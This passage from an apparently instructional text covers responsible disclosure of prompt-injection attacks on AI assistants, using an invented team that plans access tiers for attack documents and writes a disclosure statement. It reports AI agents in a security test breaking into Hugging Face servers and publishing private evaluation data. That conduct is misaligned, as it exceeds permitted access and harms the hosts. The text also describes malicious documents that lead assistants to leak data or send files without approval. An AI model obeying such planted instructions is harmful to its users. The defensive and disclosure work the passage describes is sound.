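- **The date,** unless someone independent recorded it. Maiorano relied on the change history of a code repository, which its owner can rewrite.
- **Secrecy.** The hash would be the same if a hundred other people had copies.

The team in the invented case already has its results, so a commitment made now can't show that the team chose the documents before seeing those results. It can still show that the team didn't replace any documents after the developers responded. The team should publish C with its general warning on 8 March.

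### Who gets access

Controlled access tends to favour people with connections. Schwarz's restricted set is for vendors and reviewers, so an independent researcher has no clear way to get it. At MLCommons, one member organisation had already reviewed the attack code. Several of the benchmark's authors work for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models tested came from Google. A rival developer could reasonably ask who has seen the attacks, though this is no evidence that anyone misused their access.

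Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Maple and colleagues disclosed that one of the tested models had helped generate the prompts for one attack, which may have made its result look worse. The attacks are secret, so readers would not know this without that disclosure.

It would help if the team published its eligibility rules, gave reasons for refusals and accepted applicants without an institution. The team could also run tests for other people, so that they get results without needing the documents. MLCommons plans to offer its benchmark this way. But applicants would have to trust the team with access to their product, and a developer could use repeated attempts to tune its product to the hidden test. A limit of two or three attempts a year would reduce such tuning.

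The other objection is that restricted material leaks. If each of n recipients independently has a chance q of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 20 recipients and an invented 2% yearly chance of a leak from each, the chance of at least one leak is 33% in the first year and 55% over two years. Honest recipients can leak files too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Heldt and colleagues note that the agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Recipients should therefore keep restricted files away from any agent that can reach the internet.

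Access restrictions that prevent a leak for only a year can still reduce misuse, because developers have had that year to improve their products. They do less to prevent contamination. After a leak, new scores on the documents are unreliable, and people may keep trusting them if nobody notices the leak. The documents used to measure progress should therefore go to far fewer people than those used to develop fixes.

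### Conditions for the 600 documents

The team can satisfy both needs by dividing the corpus. With 30 templates of 20 documents each, a reasonable split would be:

| Set | Size | Who receives it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sample | 2 templates, 40 documents | Anyone | Learning the format and trying the test software |
| Repair set | 14 templates, 280 documents | Approved applicants | Testing and training defences |
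| Test set | 14 templates, 280 documents | One outside auditor | Checking whether repairs work on unfamiliar documents |

The document that worked on seven assistants has to go in the repair set, because the developers already have it. After a developer changes its product, the team can compare how often the attack works with documents from the repair and test sets. If it still works with 5% of the repair documents and 40% of the test documents, the change mostly blocks the documents the developer was given.

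The public sample shouldn't contain working payloads. The team can replace each one with a made-up command that only a simulated assistant obeys, and publish that assistant with the scoring code. Other people could then run the whole test without getting an attack that works on a real product.

The following terms are a draft for the team to adapt:

| Condition | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Inert addresses | Every address uses the ending ".invalid", which nobody can register. The test software records attempted messages. |
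| Markers | Every file carries the same unique string. The test software removes it before an assistant reads the document. |
| Public sample | The 40 altered documents, the simulated assistant and the scoring code are free to download. |
| Eligibility | Anyone who builds, tests or defends assistants may apply, with or without an institution. Applicants name a responsible person and describe an isolated test system. |
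| Permitted use | Recipients may test systems they own or have permission to test, and may train defences on the repair set. They may not pass it on. They store it encrypted, where no search tool or assistant can index it. |
| Logging | The team records who received which files and when. Recipients report a suspected leak within one day and delete the files after a year unless the team renews their access. |
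| Appeal | The team decides within 14 days and gives reasons. A person outside the team and the affected companies hears appeals. |
| Review date | 30 April 2028, or sooner after a leak or a real attack. |

Inert addresses prevent accidents but not misuse. They are still better than addresses on a domain the team owns, because if the registration lapsed, a stranger could buy the domain and receive people's files. The new domain ending might make an assistant suspicious, so the team should repeat some of its tests with the altered documents. Replacing an address also changes the document's hash, so the team needs to commit to both versions.

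The shared marker lets the team search for leaked copies and other developers exclude the files from training data. Removing it during tests is important, because otherwise an assistant could learn to recognise the marker and ignore the attack. To trace a leak, the team can add a few documents that differ for each recipient. This leaves the original documents and their hashes unchanged, though two recipients who compared their copies could find the additions.

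The seven developers should be able to request the repair set as soon as they receive the team's report, and other applicants after the results come out on 30 April 2027. The eligibility rules will stop casual copying, but not a determined attacker with a plausible cover story. The records will help the team warn people if something goes wrong.

At the review date, the team should release the repair set unless it can identify products that are still at risk and show that the set's documents work clearly better than public ones. Without this default, temporary secrecy could easily become permanent. The test set should stay private as long as anyone uses it to check repairs.

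All this requires someone to answer applications and run tests for at least a year. A small team may have to ask a university or another trusted institution to take over the corpus. If none agrees, the team should publish the sample, send the repair set to the seven developers and not offer wider access that it can't supervise.

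## Writing and checking the disclosure statement

The research team in the invented case has decided whom to tell, when to publish and what to withhold. Readers can't see its emails, so it has to report these decisions in a disclosure statement, a short passage that usually appears in a paper's ethics section. A sentence such as "we followed responsible disclosure" gives readers nothing to check. A useful statement covers seven points:

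- **Recipients:** the companies and coordinators that got a report. If naming them would point attackers to unfixed products, the finder can publish a count and give reviewers the names.
- **Channel:** how each report went out, such as a security address, a web form or a coordinator's platform.
- **Dates:** when each report went out.
- **Answers:** what each recipient said or did, including refusals and silence.
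- **Withheld material:** which payloads, code or results the finder has not published.
- **Reasons:** why the finder withheld them.
- **Access:** who can obtain the material, how to apply, and when the restriction ends or comes up for review.

If the finder decided not to tell an obvious recipient, the statement should include that too, with the reason.

### Words for a vendor's response

Finders need to be careful with the words they use for what happened after a report. These definitions separate five outcomes that are easy to confuse:

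| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | The finder sent a report through a suitable channel | The message, with its date and address |
| Acknowledged | Someone at the vendor replied that the report had arrived | The reply |
| Confirmed | The vendor reproduced the problem or agreed that it exists | The vendor's reply or advisory |
| Mitigated | A change made the attack rarer, harder or less harmful | Test results from before and after |
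| Fixed | The reported behaviour has stopped, and users have the change | A version number and a failed attempt to repeat the attack |

An automatic reply shows only that the message arrived, so it doesn't count as an acknowledgement.

Wu and colleagues could truthfully have written "We disclosed our findings to 67 vendors" about their email attack, but many readers would have assumed that most of those vendors had acted on them, when only about a third had even acknowledged the risk.

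The outcomes don't always come in order. A developer may change its product without ever replying, in which case the finder can report when the attack stopped working and that the developer hasn't answered. For a general weakness, "mitigated" is usually the strongest accurate word. Even for a product defect, a short retest alone isn't enough to justify "fixed". If an attack fails in all 10 runs, the Wilson interval used earlier still includes success rates of up to 28%. After 100 failed runs, the upper limit is about 4%.

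### A withdrawn claim

Leong's paper on memory attacks shows why readers need these details. In the previous version, Leong stated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received the findings before release. In the current version, Leong withdraws that statement as incorrect and says that no vendor heard about the results before publication. The correction appears in both the ethics section and a table of eight claims that Leong has withdrawn or changed. Publishing a correction is much better than quietly deleting the sentence, because people who read the earlier version may have relied on it.

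Leong doesn't explain how the error occurred. Several simple checks would have exposed it, whatever the cause:

- **Ask for the messages.** There were none, so a request for a copy of any one of the three reports would have been enough.
- **Ask for a date and channel for each company.** An author has to look these up, which would probably have revealed the mistake before publication.
- **Compare the dates with the experiments.** Leong ran the main tests of commercial models for the earlier version on 28 and 29 June 2026. A report of those results can't have an earlier date.
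- **Ask the companies.** This is the weakest check, because a vendor can lose a genuine report, but three companies with no record of one would have been a good reason to ask the author again.

The paper also shows why a statement should identify which results the vendors received. In the earlier version, GPT-5.1 leaked information in 12.2% of 172 runs. After Leong fixed the memory-tool bug, it leaked information in all 10 runs. If OpenAI did receive the earlier figure, Leong would have needed to send a correction.

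Leong now gives reasons that could explain the lack of notice. Earlier papers had already described this class of attack, the tests used ordinary access to the models, and the results describe "not an undisclosed implementation flaw" but behaviour that anyone could observe. An attacker must also already have a malicious document in the collection. All of this may be true, but the same paragraph lists results for particular models, including a pre-release version of Gemini that leaked in every run. A vendor can't learn how its own product performs from earlier papers on the class of attack.

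Leong's later test of a possible defence might also have been useful to the vendors. Three commercial models, acting as filters, each flagged the malicious document in all 50 trials and none of the harmless documents shown with it. The test used only one malicious document, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks, but it would have been worth including in a report.

No vendor received the malicious document privately before Leong released it, so defenders and attackers got access at the same time. The current statement is accurate about the lack of notice, and readers can now judge the decision to release without it. Leong could still send the three reports, but doesn't mention having done so.

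### What conferences require

Conference reviewers are often the first outsiders who can ask for evidence. Two leading security conferences differ in how firmly their 2027 rules require it.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is stricter about notice and strongly recommends that authors tell vendors before submitting a paper. Authors who haven't must explain why, describe their plan, and notify vendors by the deadline for replying to reviewers. The chairs allow longer delays only in exceptional cases. The rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which is broad enough to include many general weaknesses.

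USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 USENIX Security Symposium, is stricter about sharing artifacts (the code, data and other material behind a paper). It no longer requires an ethics appendix but strongly encourages one, and reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission.

| Subject | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | USENIX |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor notice | Required by the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions | No specific rule in the 2027 call, which refers authors to the 2026 ethics guidelines |
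| Dual use (a finding that can help both attackers and defenders) | Authors of new attacks should discuss in detail how people could misuse them | Authors are strongly encouraged to discuss ethical implications |
| Artifacts | Strongly encouraged | Required, unless the authors explain why they can't share them |
| Possible result of a serious ethical problem | Rejection, after review by an ethics committee | Rejection |

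The most useful rule about disclosure statements is in USENIX's 2026 guidelines, which told authors to "clearly state to whom you have disclosed vulnerabilities" and what happened as a result. The guidelines also expected authors to notify the responsible parties as soon as they found a vulnerability, unless they had strong reasons to wait, and suggested using a coordinator when a weakness affects many organisations. For 2027, USENIX encourages authors to consult the 2026 guidelines, mainly for examples and methods of analysis. Unfortunately, the instruction to name recipients is now harder to find, even though it is easy to follow and makes false claims easier to catch.

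The two conferences could respond differently to the same timetable. USENIX's second deadline for 2027 papers is 26 January, but the team in the invented case plans to contact developers on 1 March. Under the 2026 guidelines, a paper submitted in January would need a convincing argument that the delay was good for users. At the IEEE symposium, the team could describe its plan in the submission and send the reports before replying to reviewers, but it would still have to explain the delay. Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS set their own rules, so authors should check the current ones before submitting.

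#### When authors can't share everything

The duty to share artifacts can conflict with a decision to withhold payloads. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* warns that authors who don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently will have their papers rejected, even after conditional acceptance. But USENIX's 2026 call for artifacts allowed authors to explain an omission instead, and the 2027 call accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason. A finder can therefore withhold payloads but has to justify doing so.

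The exception in USENIX's 2026 call gives the example of keeping attack methods private "before defenses are deployed". This suits a product defect, but the 2027 wording, which has no such time limit, suits a general weakness better. Neither call mentions contamination as a reason to withhold a test set, but both give their reasons only as examples, so authors can still argue that contamination is a valid one.

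USENIX wants authors to show reviewers even the artifacts they won't publish, if at all possible, through anonymous links that don't track who opens them. This conflicts with the team's draft access terms, which require a record of everyone who receives the restricted documents. A reviewer may also work for a company whose product the team tested, because the listed conflicts of interest mainly concern ties to the authors. The team's private test set could then reach a developer whose repairs it is meant to check.

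The team can reasonably submit the public sample, the scoring code and the edited logs, and use the required open science appendix to explain what is missing. It can also ask the chairs whether a reviewer without ties to the affected companies could inspect some of the payloads. Reviewers would have less evidence than with full access, but they could still check the scoring and confirm that the attack documents exist.

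### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can check most disclosure statements in five steps:

1. List the products that failed the tests. Match each one to a recipient or to a reason for not sending a report.
2. Put the dates in order. A report has to come after the tests it describes, and early enough for the recipient to have made any changes the authors mention.
3. Compare words such as "confirmed" and "fixed" with the evidence for them.
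4. Compare the reasons with the rest of the paper and the released files. If the authors say they have withheld the payload, it shouldn't be in their code repository.
5. Ask for copies of the reports, with names and other identifying details removed.

The last step should cover every report if the number is manageable. If the authors claim to have sent seven reports but sent only six, a reviewer who asks for one at random has a 14% chance of choosing the missing one.

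Reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper and have to keep it confidential, so they shouldn't contact a vendor themselves. They can ask the chairs to handle the evidence. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, authors can add new material to their reply only if the chosen format allows it and reviewers have requested it, so a reviewer who wants copies of the evidence has to ask for them. Papers under review there also can't include full CVE identifiers, because these could reveal the authors, so a missing identifier isn't a bad sign.

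Some wording should prompt a question:

| Warning sign | Why it matters | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "We will notify the vendors" | The authors may never do it | When will the reports go out, and who will check? |
| No dates | Readers can't tell whether vendors had time to act | When did each report go out? |
| "Responsible disclosure" with no recipient | The phrase doesn't establish that anyone got a report | Who received it, and through which channel? |
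| "No vendor is at fault" beside results for named products | A vendor may be able to improve its own result | Did that vendor receive its result? |

None of these proves that the authors did anything wrong. A plan to disclose is acceptable in an early submission if the conference allows it, but the published paper should replace it with dates and outcomes. Reviewers should also distinguish a poor statement, which the authors can fix in a few minutes, from a failure to notify vendors. Failure to notify may be a reason to reject the paper, especially if people are using the affected products and the vendors could reduce the risk.

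### A model statement

For the team's statement, suppose that four of the seven developers have replied by 30 April 2027 and the missing confirmation step has been added. These outcomes and the test results are invented, and "Assistant D" stands in for the product's real name.

> On 1 March 2027, we reported the false-instruction attack to CERT/CC and to the security contacts of the seven developers whose assistants failed (named in the results). By 30 April, four had acknowledged our report. Two of these had confirmed the attack, and one had mitigated it, cutting successful attacks from 16 to 3 in 20 runs. The other three did not reply through either channel we tried. We also reported Assistant D's missing confirmation step through its developer's security form on 1 March. The developer fixed it on 26 March, and the assistant sent no files without approval in our 100 retests. We did not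 notify the four model vendors, because the attack was already public and the failures involved all four vendors' models. We withhold working payloads because attackers could use them on unrepaired products. People who build, test or defend assistants can apply to us for 280 test documents. An auditor holds another 280 privately for testing repairs. We will review access by 30 April 2028.

The team should keep the messages and test logs that support each sentence of the statement. If a developer replies later, the team can add a dated update and leave the original text in place, so readers can see what was true on the day of publication.
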